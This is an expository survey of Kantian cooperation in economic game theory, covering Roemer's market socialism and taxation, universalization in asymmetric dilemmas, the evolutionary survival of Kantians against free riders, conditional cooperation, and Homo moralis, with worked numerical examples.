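Transferring income beforehand again helps people who scale gifts. Both do better than at the Nash equilibrium if the richer person gives the poorer one between 0.67 and 1.33. A transfer of 1 makes their incomes equal, and scaling gifts then gives each a product of 4.5, the same as when they scale consumption and consume equal amounts.

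### Measuring sameness by payoffs

Alberto Grillo thinks that cooperation should benefit everyone who takes part. *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Grillo 2026) uses a similar model in which the incomes are 1 and 3. At the Nash equilibrium, the poorer person gives nothing and the richer one gives 1.5, so their products are 1.5 and 2.25. If each gives half of their income, the poorer person's product falls to 1 and the richer one's rises to 3. This example has no additive Kantian equilibrium.

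Grillo proposes that people's actions count as alike if, taken together, they give everyone the same gain over the Nash equilibrium. Each person then asks which action they would choose if everyone else acted alike in this sense. Everyone wants the equal gain to be as large as possible, so they agree on what each should do. In the example, the poorer person gives 0.1875 and the richer one 1.8125, and the products rise to 1.625 and 2.375, a gain of 0.125 for each. By construction, nobody can end up worse off than at the Nash equilibrium, and Grillo proves that the outcome is efficient if the set of possible payoffs has a regular shape.

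The two people could also reach this outcome if the richer one gave the poorer one 0.625 and then each gave half of their income to the park. But the transfer has to be part of a binding deal, because once the poorer person has the 0.625, they would rather return to Nash behaviour, which would now give each of them a product of 1.78. A transfer large enough to remove this temptation would have to exceed 0.78, and the richer person would then be worse off than if they had made no transfer. With incomes of 2 and 4, the problem does not arise, because both people want to follow the rule after a transfer of 1.

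Grillo acknowledges that his proposal has the drawback of requiring people to compare their payoffs. If both people's payoffs are the logarithms of the products, as in the model by Sloev and Lianos, they rank every outcome as before. But an equal gain now means that both products rise by the same percentage, and the products become 1.6 and 2.4. The result therefore depends on how people measure their payoffs, though no longer on how they measure their actions.

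Equal gains are also only one possibility. Grillo shows that people can use universalisation to reach any efficient outcome that makes everyone better off than the Nash equilibrium, if they treat actions as the same when the gains are split in the same proportions as at that outcome. They must therefore agree on the target outcome before they can agree on what counts as doing the same, much as the countries must agree on their floors. But Grillo's rule, unlike the floors, cannot leave country 2 with a payoff of −1.22.

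Salonia instead measures sameness by sacrifice. Someone who considers changing their action imagines that the others also change theirs, by enough to give up an equal amount of whatever they are aiming at. This rule gives the same predictions as Roemer's in symmetric games, and renaming the actions does not affect it. However, Grillo points out that each person works out these sacrifices separately, holding the other's action fixed. When they act together, the sacrifices may be unequal, and the outcome may be inefficient or leave someone worse off than at the Nash equilibrium.

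## Work and taxes in Roemer's market socialism

An income tax can turn paid work into a social dilemma. Suppose a government takes half of everyone's earnings and divides the money equally among the population. Someone who works an extra hour keeps only half of the pay, and the other half is divided among everyone. People therefore stop working even though what they would produce in another hour is worth more than the effort. Economists call this waste the deadweight loss of taxation, and it is a standard reason for thinking that a society must give up some efficiency to become more equal. Roemer argues that the loss comes from Nash optimisation and would disappear if workers were Kantian.

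### Cohen's design problem

Roemer takes his question from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who wrote in 2009 that the main obstacle to socialism was ignorance of how to design an economy that would run on cooperation, rather than selfishness. Capitalism already has a design, in which people own property, trade at prices that balance supply and demand, and look after their own interests. By the first theorem of welfare economics, competitive markets lead to a Pareto efficient outcome under certain conditions. Roemer wants a similar theorem for people with a cooperative ethos, but he thinks a socialist economy should also be fairly equal.

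Earlier designs for market socialism mostly changed who controlled investment and who received the profits. In Oscar Lange and Fred Taylor's 1938 model, the state controlled investment and a planning board adjusted prices. According to Roemer, these models contained few new ideas about wages, which make up at least 60 percent of national income in advanced economies. None included a formal account of people cooperating when they decide how much to work.

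### The model

The economy in Roemer's 2018 paper produces a single good, which people can consume or use as capital. One firm makes it from labour and capital, though the results also hold with many firms and goods. Citizens own some of the firm's shares and the state owns the rest. The state also owns all the capital and rents it to the firm, which maximises its profit at the going prices. The state uses its rent and its share of the profits to buy some of the good as future capital. The government taxes all other income at a flat rate t and divides the revenue equally among the citizens. Prices adjust until supply equals demand for labour, capital and the good.

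Apart from the role of the state, this model differs from the standard model of a competitive economy only in how people decide how much to work. Their labour supplies must form an additive Kantian equilibrium, meaning that no worker would like everyone to add or subtract the same amount of labour. Roemer (2017), in *A Design for Market Socialism*, calls the result a Walras-Kant equilibrium, partly after Léon Walras, the nineteenth-century founder of market equilibrium theory. He measures labour in efficiency units, as in the lake example, so every unit earns the same wage w.

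### Why the tax rate drops out

The tax scholar Daniel Shaviro (2019), in *Roemer paper on Kantian cooperation, part 2*, illustrates the idea with a society of ten people and a tax of 100 percent. If only one person earns an extra $100, the government collects $100 more and her equal share rises by $10. If all ten earn an extra $100, the government collects $1,000 more and her share rises by $100. A Kantian considers what would happen if everyone earned more, so she counts the full $100.

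The same thing happens at any tax rate. Worker i, who supplies Eᵢ units of labour, has an income of

(1 − t)wEᵢ + (1 − t)θᵢΠ + (t/n)(Y − S),

where Π is the firm's profit, θᵢ is the worker's share of it, n is the number of people, Y is the value of everything the firm produces and S is the state's untaxed income. Now let everyone work one more unit:

- The worker's wages after tax rise by (1 − t)w.
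- Profit does not change to first order, because the firm has already hired labour up to the point where one more unit adds output worth exactly w. The state's income therefore does not change either.
- Total taxable income rises by nw, so each person's equal payment rises by tw.

The total gain is (1 − t)w + tw = w, the wage before tax, so a Kantian worker works until the burden of the last unit of labour equals w. That unit also adds w to output, so the marginal cost of effort equals the marginal product, which is the condition for efficiency. A Nash optimiser in a large economy counts only (1 − t)w and stops working too soon.

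Roemer's theorem is that every Walras-Kant equilibrium is Pareto efficient, whatever the tax rate. Voters could then choose the rate by deciding how much equality they want, without worrying about lost output. A second theorem shows that an equilibrium exists at every tax rate below 100 percent if

- returns to production do not increase, and the production function meets some standard technical conditions;
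- each person's utility function is strictly concave;
- people consume more when their income rises.

These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. The existence theorem excludes a tax rate of 100 percent, which would make incomes completely equal, but an equilibrium can exist at that rate too.

Efficiency has an unusual meaning here, because Roemer counts the state as one of the agents, and its payoff is the amount of the good it obtains for investment. Even if the state invests so much that all the citizens would rather consume some of that output now, the outcome counts as efficient, because the change would leave the state with less to invest. Roemer acknowledges this. His model has only one period, so it cannot compare present and future consumption. The theorem therefore establishes that people work the right amount, but the state could still invest too much, as Roemer says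 most economists believe the Soviet Union and China did.

### The temptation to work less

For example, suppose a large economy has a wage of 1, no profits and a 50 percent tax. Everyone is equally skilled, and supplying E units of labour is as bad as losing E²/2 in income. Nash optimisers work until the burden of one more unit, E, equals the after-tax wage of 0.5, so they supply 0.5 units. Kantian workers work until it equals the full wage, so they supply 1 unit.

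| | Labour | Wages after tax | Equal payment | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is a Nash optimiser | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Everyone is Kantian | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A lone Nash optimiser among Kantians | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| A lone Kantian among Nash optimisers | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The payoffs are ordered as in the prisoner's dilemma. A group of Kantians does better than a group of Nash optimisers, but any one Kantian could do better still by working less and collecting a payment funded by the others' work.

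At a tax rate of t, everyone gets 1/2 if all are Kantian and (1 − t²)/2 if all are Nash optimisers, while a lone Nash optimiser among Kantians gets (1 + t²)/2. Everyone therefore gains t²/2 when all follow the Kantian rule, and one person who breaks it gains another t²/2. Each of these gains is only 0.005 at a tax of 10 percent, but 0.5 at 100 percent. At 100 percent, Nash optimisers do no work and get nothing, while a single idler among Kantians gets 1, twice as much as the people who work. So the rule is most valuable at the high tax rates that would bring incomes close to equality, where people also gain most by abandoning it.

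### Equal pay rises, unequal hours

As in the hunting party, the additive rule depends on what counts as the same extra work. Here labour is measured in efficiency units, so the same extra labour earns the same extra pay. Shaviro imagines a woman who can earn $100 an hour in a society where everyone else earns $5. She has to ask what would happen if everyone earned $100 more, which would take her one hour and the others twenty. If she asked instead what would happen if everyone worked one more hour, the tax would affect her decision again, because at a rate of 50 percent she would keep $50 of her extra pay and her equal share of the tax revenue would rise by only about $2.50.

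Maniquet (2019), in *Comments on John Roemer's first welfare theorem of market socialism*, observes that if everyone has the same tastes and taxation equalizes incomes, more productive people end up worse off because they work more. Suppose half the workers earn 1 an hour and half earn 2, and the burden of work is half the square of the hours. If they are Kantians, the less productive work one hour and the more productive work two. With a 100 percent tax, everybody receives 2.5, but the payoff is 2 for the less productive and 0.5 for the more productive. A 50 percent tax gives both groups a payoff of 1.25.

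A flat tax can equalise payoffs here because of the form chosen for the burden of work, but in other cases the tax rate has to vary with income. Maniquet shows that Kantian workers could still ignore such a tax if they had a different idea of what it means for everyone to do the same. Each would imagine the others adjusting their hours so that everyone's tax bill changed by the same amount. If two people earn the same wage and face marginal tax rates of 20 and 40 percent, an extra hour by the person taxed at 20 percent is matched by an extra half-hour from the other. Maniquet finds this reasoning less plausible than Roemer's, and he does not believe that people in real societies now have either ethos.

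Shaviro raises another problem with people who earn the same wage but have different tastes. Someone who cares a lot about consumption works longer, and the tax transfers some of the extra earnings to someone who prefers leisure. The outcome is still efficient, but Shaviro finds it "a bit perverse" to take money from the person who values it more.

### Learning and trusting the rule

Roemer thinks that workers would need to want to cooperate, understand that the rule leads to good results, and trust that most others will follow it. The rule is at least simple to apply. A Kantian works until the burden of another hour equals the pay before tax, whereas a Nash optimiser stops when it equals the pay after tax. Maniquet notes that a worker who knows the theorem does not need to calculate how everyone's extra work would change the equal payment.

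A few people may already think this way. An eminent philosopher told Shaviro that he decided whether to accept consulting work by looking at the fee before tax. He apparently felt it was wrong to ignore the part taken in tax, since that money went to the public. Shaviro is unsure how many people reason like this, because what cooperation seems to require depends heavily on the situation. He suggests that trust in government and in other taxpayers might encourage such reasoning, as it seems to encourage people to pay their taxes honestly.

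As in the prisoner's dilemma, understanding and trust would not remove the temptation to break the rule. Breaches would also be hard to notice. Lobster fishers in Maine can see who has set too many traps, but nobody can easily tell whether a colleague went home early to avoid tax or to see the children. Following the rule at work therefore takes more inner commitment than in many of the small communities that Roemer uses as examples.

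### Unions

Roemer suggests that a national confederation of unions could do the Kantian calculation for its members. He later conjectured that the strong Nordic unions had done something similar in negotiating with employers and governments, but he left this for further research. A union could deal with the temptation to work less by negotiating binding hours, but its members would then be following a contract rather than a moral rule that needs no enforcement. The union would also need to know its members' tastes and skills, since the efficient hours differ from person to person.

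Unions also make it harder to assume that workers take the wage as given. Roemer (2019), in *What is socialism today*, acknowledges this as a weak point in the argument. The Kantian imagines everyone working more, but if everyone did, the wage would normally fall. The derivation leaves out this fall. Individual workers might ignore it too, but a union that sets everyone's hours probably would not.

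Changing the example shows how much this might matter. Suppose that when everyone supplies E units, output per worker is 1.5E − E²/4, so the wage is 1.5 − E/2. The efficient amount of labour and the wage at that amount are both still 1. Suppose also that a few rich people own all the shares and the tax is 50 percent. If the workers take the effect on the wage into account, they would most like everyone to supply about 0.86 units, because working less keeps the wage up at the expense of profits. The union would then behave much like a cartel, and the additive Kantian rule would no longer be efficient.

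### Investors and the sharing economy

In the 2018 model the state does all the investing. Roemer noted that if private citizens also invested, their investments would have to form an additive Kantian equilibrium too, and he thought this less plausible than the assumption about work. A year later, he made this assumption about investment in a model of social democracy, in which firms are privately owned and taxes redistribute income. Each person takes part in two games, one as a worker and one as an investor, and asks in each whether they would like everyone to supply a little more. The outcome is again efficient at any tax rate.

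Kantian workers could also limit pollution in this economy if it harms everybody equally. Suppose each extra unit of output per head does harm worth 0.2 to everyone. A Kantian worker in the original example then values a unit of labour at 0.8 instead of 1, and supplies the efficient 0.8 units. But Nash optimisers would supply the same amount under a flat tax of 20 percent, without having to adopt Kantian reasoning.

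In Roemer's second proposal, the sharing economy, firms have no shareholders. They pay wages and interest, then divide the remaining profit between a fund for workers and a fund for investors. Workers share their fund in proportion to their labour, and investors share theirs in proportion to their capital. Workers and investors both use the multiplicative rule, and the outcome is efficient however society splits the profit between the two funds. Roemer knows of no efficient way to tax incomes in this economy. Under a flat tax, if everyone worked 1 percent more, a person who already worked twice the average would pay twice as much in extra tax as they got back.

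To compare these systems, Roemer simulated an economy based on the American corporate sector, with 127 million workers and an output of $9.5 trillion under a 30 percent tax. When the workers became Kantian, output rose to $9.7 trillion, so the deadweight loss was about 2 percent. The loss is small because he assumed that a 10 percent rise in pay makes people work only about 1 percent more. If people responded five times as strongly, the same equations would give a loss of about 8.5 percent. If his assumption is right, ordinary taxation already redistributes income with little loss of output, and society has less need for Kantian workers. A stronger response would make Kantian workers more valuable, but those who gave up the rule would also cut their work by more.

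In the simulated sharing economy, incomes remained very unequal whether the profits went to workers or to investors. Roemer concluded that such an economy would need either a large redistribution of wealth or an income tax, which would probably be inefficient. He did not reject the sharing economy, because people might cooperate more readily if only those who contribute labour or capital receive part of the product. *The Market and Workplace in a Democratic Socialism* (2022) notes that his sharing economy does not include workplace democracy.

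### What makes it socialist?

Roemer used to define socialism by who owns property, as many socialists do. In a 2019 interview with Phenomenal World, *Exploitation, Cooperation, and Distributive Justice*, he said that capitalism and socialism also differ in their ethos, which is individualistic under capitalism and cooperative under socialism. He was undecided about which of his models was the most attractive, but he thought a democratic socialism would have to pay people a return on their savings, since no electorate would vote to confiscate them. By his calculation, Americans between the 50th and 99th percentiles own 56 percent of the country's financial wealth. Rather than confiscate savings, he would restrict large inheritances, because they give some children a better start than others.

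The theorem depends mainly on the change of ethos, and Roemer says least about how to achieve it. In *Roemer's Socialism*, a critic on the blog Overcoming Bias objects that he offers no means of making people more cooperative, although countries, firms and political parties have long competed to find one. Roemer points to the United States between 1930 and 1970, when he thinks very high taxes on the rich showed a more cooperative spirit. In 1960 the 400 richest Americans paid close to 60 percent of their income in tax, compared with a little over 20 percent today. The critic does not accept high taxes as evidence of useful cooperation. Even if voters supported the taxes out of solidarity, that would not show that those who paid them ignored the tax when deciding how much to work, as the theorem requires.

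It is also unclear how a society could reach this system, because redistribution and Kantian behaviour each depend on the other. Roemer agrees with Cohen that people are unlikely to cooperate with others who are much richer, so he expects Kantian behaviour to require a substantial redistribution of income. But under the theorem, redistribution avoids waste only if people are already Kantian. A government that began with today's workers would have to impose high taxes on Nash optimisers, accept the loss of output, and hope that greater equality would change how they think. Roemer said in 2018 that he was offering a design for a possible future, not trying to explain how to get there.

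## Cooperators who meet free riders

In the market socialism example, a lone Nash optimiser earned more than the Kantians who paid for the common fund. If people copy those who do well, or if those who do well have more descendants, a moral rule whose followers do worse than selfish people may disappear, however good the results are when everyone follows it.

Each of the two neighbours with a shared garden gets a payoff equal to the total hours worked minus half the square of their own hours. Two Nash optimisers work one hour each and get 1.5, while two Kantians work two hours each and get 2.

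Suppose a Kantian lives next to a Nash optimiser, who works one hour whatever the Kantian does. The Kantian works x hours and uses the multiplicative rule, asking whether they would prefer both neighbours to scale their hours up or down by the same factor. As both scale up, the Kantian's benefit grows at the rate x + 1 and the burden at the rate x². The Kantian wants no change when x² = x + 1, which gives about 1.618 hours.

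| | Neighbour is Kantian | Neighbour is a Nash optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of a Kantian | 2 | 1.309 |
| Payoff of a Nash optimiser | 2.118 | 1.5 |

These payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma. The Kantian in the mixed pair would do better by behaving like a Nash optimiser. If people meet at random and a share k of them are Kantian, Kantians average 1.309 + 0.691k and Nash optimisers average 1.5 + 0.618k. Nash optimisers earn 0.191 more when Kantians are rare and 0.118 more when nearly everyone is Kantian. The share of Kantians therefore falls from any starting point, and the average payoff falls with it, from 2 towards 1.5.

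The problem also arises beyond this example. Sloev and Lianos prove that if each person gains a fixed amount from every unit that either contributes, and each further unit costs the contributor steadily more, a Kantian paired with a Nash optimiser always gets less than each person would in a pair of Nash optimisers, and the Nash optimiser always gets more.

### Recognising the other player

In *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization*, Curry and Roemer (2012) asked when natural selection would favour Kantians. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs to play a game once, and whichever type earns more on average becomes more common. Curry and Roemer leave open whether people inherit their type or adopt it from experience. Whether selection favours Kantians depends on whether players can see each other's type.

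Suppose players can tell whether they are facing a Kantian or a Nash optimiser. Curry and Roemer assume that a Kantian who meets a Nash optimiser also plays as a Nash optimiser, since there is no point in asking what both should do if the other player isn't asking. In the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, two Kantians then get 3 each, while the players in every other pair defect and get 1 each. Kantians never do worse than Nash optimisers and sometimes do better, so they take over the population.

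If players cannot see each other's type, a Kantian must use the same strategy against both types. Curry and Roemer assume that the Kantian expects other Kantians to cooperate with the same probability p and expects Nash optimisers to defect. With the standard payoffs, the Kantian gets 1 + 3p − p² on average against another Kantian and 1 − p against a Nash optimiser. The best p is 1 as long as Nash optimisers make up no more than half the population. It falls to 3/4 when they make up 60 percent and to zero at 75 percent.

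Nash optimisers do better here whenever Kantians cooperate at all, because both types face the same mixture of opponents and defecting earns more against any of them. When the population is evenly split, for example, Kantians average 1.5 and Nash optimisers average 3. Curry and Roemer conclude that Nash optimisers drive Kantians to extinction unless the Kantians stop cooperating first. With the standard payoffs, Kantians avoid extinction because they cooperate less and less as their share falls towards a quarter, until those who remain behave just like Nash optimisers.

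Curry and Roemer find the same pattern in a game where chance picks one of two players to divide a sum of money. A Nash optimiser keeps everything if picked, while two Kantians who recognise each other split the money equally. Kantians do better than Nash optimisers if types are visible, because people who dislike risk prefer a guaranteed half to an even chance of everything or nothing. If types are hidden, Kantians keep more than half but still do worse than Nash optimisers. For example, if each player's payoff is the square root of the money they get and half the population are Nash optimisers, a Kantian keeps 80 percent.

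Kantians therefore need a reliable way to identify themselves. In 1990 the economist Arthur Robson considered whether a "secret handshake" could serve this purpose, but Curry and Roemer explain why it would fail in their two games. It would work only until a Nash optimiser learned the signal, used it to attract cooperation and then defected. Curry and Roemer are more hopeful about signals in human societies that also punish. Kantians defect against Nash optimisers, so defection alone doesn't prove that someone is selfish, but a person who exchanged the Kantian signal with a partner and then defected would have no such excuse. The discussion of team reasoning returns to how people might recognise trustworthy partners.

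### Counting from the Nash contribution

Curry and Roemer's Kantians protect themselves by abandoning their rule when they meet a free rider. Sloev and Lianos show that a Kantian can keep the same rule with everyone if the rule scales only what each person contributes above the Nash level. This is one of the choices of scale discussed in the two-country case.

In the garden, the Nash level is one hour, and a Nash optimiser works no extra hours. A Kantian considers scaling up both neighbours' extra hours, but zero multiplied by any factor is still zero, so only the Kantian's own hours would change. The Kantian therefore faces the same decision as a Nash optimiser and also works one hour, so each gets 1.5. Two Kantians can still each work one extra hour and get 2.

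When a share k of the population is Kantian, Kantians now average 1.5 + 0.5k, while Nash optimisers always get 1.5. The Kantian type is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few Nash optimisers who enter a nearly all-Kantian population earn less and die out. The Nash type is not stable, because a few Kantians among Nash optimisers earn as much as the others when they meet a Nash optimiser and more when they meet each other.

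These are the payoffs that Curry and Roemer's Kantians would get by switching rules, and they again depend on the assumption that players can see each other's type. If types were hidden and Kantians applied the new rule to a random neighbour, each Kantian would work 1 + k hours and earn k²/2 less than a Nash optimiser. This gap is 0.125 when half the population is Kantian. Kantians would never earn more than Nash optimisers, but they would die out slowly because the gap shrinks quickly as they become rare.

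Sloev and Lianos also assume, as they do when people count from zero, that two Kantians reach the better of two equilibria. Two Kantians who stayed at one hour each would earn 1.5, and their type would have no advantage. Both must know the Nash contribution and count from it, and Sloev and Lianos leave open how people would choose that starting point. It is convenient in the garden because the Nash optimiser's best contribution never depends on what the other neighbour does.

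It also matters that people meet in pairs. Suppose four neighbours share a garden, and each gets the total hours worked minus half the square of their own hours. If three of them are Kantians who apply their rule to hours above the Nash contribution, each benefits from the others' extra hours, so they no longer cut those hours to zero. Each Kantian works three hours and gets 5.5, while the free rider works one hour and gets 9.5. Four Kantians would get only 8 each, so a newcomer who did not follow the rule would do better than the Kantians.

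More generally, if m of the other people in a group are Kantian, being Kantian instead of selfish changes a person's payoff by m(2 − m)/2, whatever the size of the group. The change is a gain of 0.5 with one other Kantian, zero with two, and a loss with three or more. The protection that works against one free rider in a pair therefore fails in most larger groups. The Kantians in these groups cannot withhold their extra work from the free rider without also withholding it from each other.

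### Shepherds, and countries that cut emissions

This distinction between wanting everyone to do something and wanting all Kantians to do it is central to *The Tragedy of the Commons and Socialization* (Bezin and Ponthière, 2016). The paper studies shepherds who share a pasture, where every extra sheep leaves less grass for the others. Pure Kantians keep the number of sheep they would like every shepherd to keep. Impure Kantians keep the number they would like all Kantians to keep, and accept that Nash optimisers will do as they please. In the garden with four neighbours, the Kantians who counted from the Nash contribution behaved like impure Kantians.

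When Kantian shepherds keep fewer sheep, the grass improves, and each Nash shepherd gains by keeping more, which partly undoes the Kantians' restraint. For a given share of Kantians, the total number of sheep is lower if the Kantians are pure than if they are impure.

Here children learn a way of reasoning from their parents or, failing that, from the rest of society, so its survival does not depend directly on who earns more. Parents want their children to think as they do and can make an effort to teach them. In models of this kind, parents in a minority usually have more reason to make the effort, because their children are unlikely to learn the trait from anyone else. Bezin and Ponthière find that Kantians of either kind survive in the long run, whatever the initial mix. This contrasts with Curry and Roemer's result for hidden types, and it suggests that moral upbringing could preserve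 a rule that lowers its followers' payoffs.

It also means that a policy can change how people reason. Parents' efforts depend on how many sheep each type of shepherd keeps, which a government can influence. Bezin and Ponthière show that limiting the number of sheep per shepherd can reduce the share of Kantians and, in some cases, leave the pasture more crowded than with no limit. In their numerical comparisons, a weak limit can make overgrazing worse, whereas even a low tax on animals can reduce it.

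The atmosphere is a shared resource like the pasture, and several economists have modelled climate policy with both Kantians and Nash optimisers. According to Bezin and Ponthière, Ngo Van Long's 2015 climate game follows how the share of Kantians changes over time. In a 2017 climate model by Grafton, Kompas and Long, Kantians optimise differently when they face Nash optimisers, as they do in Curry and Roemer's model.

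Replacing the neighbours with ten countries shows how much such a change matters. Suppose each country's payoff is the total emissions cut by all ten, minus half the square of its own cut. Nash countries each cut one unit.

| | Cut by each Kantian country | Total cut | Payoff of a Kantian country | Payoff of a Nash country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Kantian countries | – | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| Five impure Kantians | 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
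| Five pure Kantians | 10 | 55 | 5 | 54.5 |
| Ten Kantians | 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

Five pure Kantian countries cut total emissions by much more than five impure ones, but each pure Kantian ends up worse off than if no country had been Kantian. They would need a sixth pure Kantian to end up better off. The Nash countries do better beside five pure Kantians than they would if all ten countries cooperated, so they would have no reason to join.

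Impure Kantians all gain from their own cooperation, but they struggle to recruit others. If a sixth country joined them, its payoff would fall from 29.5 to 22. The formula m(2 − m)/2 implies that a self-interested government would strictly gain by adopting the rule only if exactly one other country already followed it. Economists who study voluntary climate treaties find the same problem, since a country often does better outside a treaty than in it. Countries that do badly don't die out, but voters may replace a government whose restraint mostly benefits others.

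### Hunting stags together

Free riding is not always tempting. In the stag hunt, a game based on a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, or each can chase hares alone. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both Nash equilibria, but both hunters prefer the first. Roemer claimed that "in games of pure coordination, Kantians drive Nashers to extinction", by which he meant games like this, where all the players rank the equilibria the same way. *Do Kantians drive others to extinction* (Laslier 2020) shows that this need not happen.

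Suppose two hunters each get 1 if both hunt the stag and 0 if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets −1 and the hare hunter gets 0.5. Kantians always hunt the stag. If selfish players always hunted hares and Kantians made up a share y of the population, Kantians would earn 2y − 1 on average and selfish players would earn y/2, so Kantians would do better only if they made up more than two thirds of the population.

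Laslier's main objection is that selfish players would not stick to hares when stags paid better. He lets two things change at once: the share of Kantians in the population, and the frequency x with which selfish players hunt the stag. Lacombe (2023), in *Kantian evolutionary game theory*, a master's thesis that reconstructs the model, gives the average lead of Kantians over selfish players as

(1 − x)(3y/2 − 1).

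If fewer than two thirds of hunters go for the stag at the start, this lead is negative. Kantians become rarer and selfish players switch to hares, which makes the stag even less attractive, until the Kantians die out. If more than two thirds go for the stag, Kantians become more common, but selfish players also learn to hunt it. As x approaches 1, the two types behave alike and the Kantians' lead disappears. The population ends up with both types, and everyone hunts the stag.

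How much the Kantian share of the population grows depends on how quickly selfish players learn. Suppose half the population is Kantian and half of the selfish players hunt the stag, so three quarters of all hunters do. If selfish players change their hunting habits five times as fast as people change type, the equations imply that the Kantian share rises only from 50 to about 53 percent. If habits change a fifth as fast as types, it rises to about 97 percent. Laslier expects habits to change faster than types, which makes the smaller rise more likely.

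Kantians can spread more easily in a different game. Lacombe adds a third option, keeping cows, which pays 10 to each of two farmers, compared with 5 for two stag hunters and 2 for two hare hunters. Kantians keep cows. In a population of farmers and hare hunters, farming is the better choice once more than half the people farm, instead of two thirds. In his simulations, about nine out of ten starting mixtures led to a farming society. However, he spread the starting mixtures evenly over all possible ones, so a large share of them already included many Kantians, who might be rare when a moral rule first appears.

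In the stag hunt, Kantians can improve the outcome without everyone becoming Kantian. *Quick summaries of two papers on Kant and game theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that once enough people always cooperate, cooperating is the best strategy for selfish players too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player gains by defecting no matter how many Kantians there are.

### Conditional Kantians

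Many people fall between unconditional cooperators and free riders. Roemer describes conditional Kantians, who take the action they would like everyone to take once a large enough share of others are taking it. Someone with a threshold of 20 percent recycles if they see or read that at least a fifth of their community recycles. The philosopher Jon Elster calls such people quasi-moral, and uses Kantian only for those whose threshold is zero. Nash optimisers never recycle for moral reasons, however many others recycle.

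Curry and Roemer's Kantians also cooperate only above a threshold when types are hidden. With the standard payoffs, they start to cooperate when more than a quarter of the population is Kantian, and cooperate fully once half is.

Thresholds can explain why some people in a town recycle and others do not, even if nobody checks. Suppose 60 percent of households have thresholds of 60 percent or less, meaning they will recycle if at least 60 percent of households do. If exactly those households recycle, none of them wants to stop and no other household wants to start. If 70 percent recycle but only 65 percent have thresholds of 70 percent or less, some will stop. If 50 percent recycle but 55 percent have thresholds of 50 percent or less, some will start. Recycling therefore settles at 60 percent.

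Roemer draws a curve of thresholds with a stable level like this one and two unstable equilibria, one where nobody recycles and one where everybody does. If a few people start recycling in the first, others can follow, and if a few stop in the second, others can stop too. The shape of his curve is an illustration, not an estimate. If many people had moderately high thresholds and few had low ones, a small group of recyclers would give up, and a town where nobody recycled would stay that way.

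Roemer applies the same idea to strikes. Economists have explained strikes by threats against people who cross the picket line, or by the satisfaction workers get from expressing their opposition. In Roemer's model, workers care only about their income, and each chooses a probability of striking. When workers are all alike, the Kantian choice is the probability that would give each the highest expected income if everyone adopted it, and this often means striking for certain. Real strikes are rarely unanimous, which he attributes to some people not being Kantian.

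A strike can unravel if its supporters are conditional Kantians. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made a similar point about riots in 1978, and this example is adapted from his. Suppose a firm has 100 workers. One will strike whatever the others do, one needs at least one other striker, one needs at least two, and so on up to a worker who needs all 99 others. A strike by all 100 can last, since everyone's condition is met. But if the worker who needs only one other striker crosses the picket line for good, the worker who needs 99 sees only 98 others on strike and also stops. The one who needs 98 then sees only 97, and so on, until just one worker is left on strike.

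If instead no worker needed more than 90 others on strike, nine people could cross the picket line without causing anyone else to stop striking. Roemer makes the corresponding point about his curve, where cooperation unravels from the equilibrium where everyone takes part but not from the stable one.

Roemer thinks threats against strike-breakers, like those among lobster fishers, may be needed only to control a minority. In the example with 100 workers, a threat that kept one person from crossing the picket line would also keep the other 98 conditional strikers on strike, although none of them would need to fear it. But a union that relied on this would have to know who was likely to leave first and whether the remaining workers were close to their thresholds.

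## Homo moralis: people who are partly moral

A conditional Kantian follows the moral rule completely once enough other people do. The economists Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe someone who instead gives the rule a constant weight, whatever others do. If this person plays x against someone who plays y, their utility is

(1 − k) × π(x, y) + k × π(x, x).

Here π(x, y) is the payoff the person gets, and π(x, x) is the payoff they would get if the other player also chose x. The number k, between 0 and 1, is the person's degree of morality. Alger and Weibull call anyone on this scale *Homo moralis*. Someone with k = 0 is selfish, while someone with k = 1, called *Homo kantiensis*, cares only about what would happen if the other player did the same.

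Unlike Roemer, who keeps people's preferences and changes how they optimise, Alger and Weibull change the preferences. They keep Nash equilibrium, so each player does what they like best given what the other does. The weight k is part of a player's preferences, not a belief, so someone with k = 1/2 does not think that the other player has a 50% chance of copying them.

In the garden with two neighbours, *Homo moralis* works 1 + k hours, whatever the other neighbour does. Two neighbours with k = 1/2 therefore each work 1.5 hours and get a payoff of 1.875. Two selfish neighbours would each get 1.5, and two full Kantians would each get 2.

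### How much morality the prisoner's dilemma needs

Suppose the players cannot randomise. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives a utility of 3, because the actual outcome and the imagined one are both mutual cooperation. Defecting gives 5(1 − k) + k, or 5 − 4k, so cooperating is at least as good when k is at least 1/2. Against a defector, cooperating gives 3k and defecting gives 1, so cooperating is better when k is above 1/3. If both players have a k between 1/3 and 1/2, each prefers to do the opposite of the other, so in equilibrium one cooperates and the other defects.

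If they can randomise, the symmetric equilibrium changes smoothly with k. Let a player cooperate with probability p against someone who cooperates with probability q. As p rises, the actual payoff falls at the rate 1 + q, while the payoff from a common p, which is 1 + 3p − p², rises at the rate 3 − 2p. The player stops where

(1 − k)(1 + q) = k(3 − 2p).

Setting q = p gives p = (4k − 1)/(1 + k) for k between 1/4 and 2/3. Below that range both players always defect, and above it both always cooperate.

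| Degree of morality | Probability that each cooperates | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 or less | 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/4 | 1.69 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 2.56 |
| 2/3 or more | 1 | 3 |

Players who can randomise need a higher k to cooperate for certain, because near p = 1 the imagined payoff rises at a rate of only 1 while the actual payoff against a cooperator falls at a rate of 2. Even so, people in this game don't have to be fully moral to reach the efficient outcome.

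### Why evolution might favour it

Alger and Weibull ask which preferences would survive if people acted on their preferences, but the preferences spread according to the payoffs people actually received. Suppose that nearly everyone in a large population plays x and a few newcomers with different preferences play y. People meet in pairs and cannot see each other's preferences.

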